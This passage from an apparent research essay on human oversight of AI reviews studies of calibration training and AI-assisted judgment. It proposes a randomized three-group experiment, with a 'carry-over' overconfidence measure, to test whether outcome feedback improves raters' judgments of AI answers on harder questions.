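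Michael and colleagues recommend giving human judges calibration training and continuous feedback on a wide range of questions with known answers, then training an AI judge on their decisions. They list as an open problem whether people's judgments stay accurate and calibrated on very hard questions.

### Testing whether the lesson carries over

The experiments in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) test part of this. People learned to spot blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. They saw the true answer after each training picture, practised with an AI system's probabilities on display, and then took a test on the same task without feedback. Only those who had practised with the system's original, worse-calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Those probabilities were cautious, and the participants' answers became more cautious too. They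 gained little or no advantage in telling the cells apart. Everyone had seen true answers in training, so outcome feedback can't explain the difference between the groups.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) examined a tutorial meant to help people judge their own performance on logic problems. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the error fell by about a third, though some of that drop was expected because people selected for a large error tend to have a smaller one next time. When the AI system's advice was misleading, the tutorial barely changed how often people got the right answer, so knowing their own limits better didn't help them see which advice was wrong.

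Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes how to test a related question, whether using an AI fact-checker changes how well people later judge claims without it. His protocol requires new claims, a delay before the final test, and random assignment to different kinds of practice. The comparison group's task matters because people may learn from practice alone. He cites a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims better with AI help, but the judgments they made before receiving it each time showed no detectable improvement.

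A test of outcome feedback could borrow this design. Researchers would randomly divide 300 raters into three equal groups. The feedback group would judge AI answers to checkable questions, state a probability for each, and learn the truth. The practice group would judge the same answers without learning it. The control group would do something unrelated. Some weeks later, everyone would judge AI answers to harder questions that nobody could yet settle, such as how a clinical trial will turn out or how a court will rule on a pending case. The researchers would score these judgments when the answers arrived:

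carry-over = practice group's overconfidence − feedback group's overconfidence

A positive result would mean that feedback had corrected a general habit, and a negative result would mean that the easier questions had misled people. The researchers should calculate the same difference for resolution, which would rise only if raters had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. If overconfidence varies from person to person with a standard deviation of about 12 points, 100 raters in each group would give a margin of error of about 3 points either way. That is just enough to detect a 4-point effect, the size Niu and Harvey found. The researchers would also have to follow up raters who quit.

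Such a test would cover only questions that eventually get an answer, so it would leave out questions like which of two condolence letters is better. Researchers could get closer to those by testing raters on several sets of questions, each less like the training material than the last. If the benefit shrinks from one set to the next, a company shouldn't count on it for questions even less like the training material.
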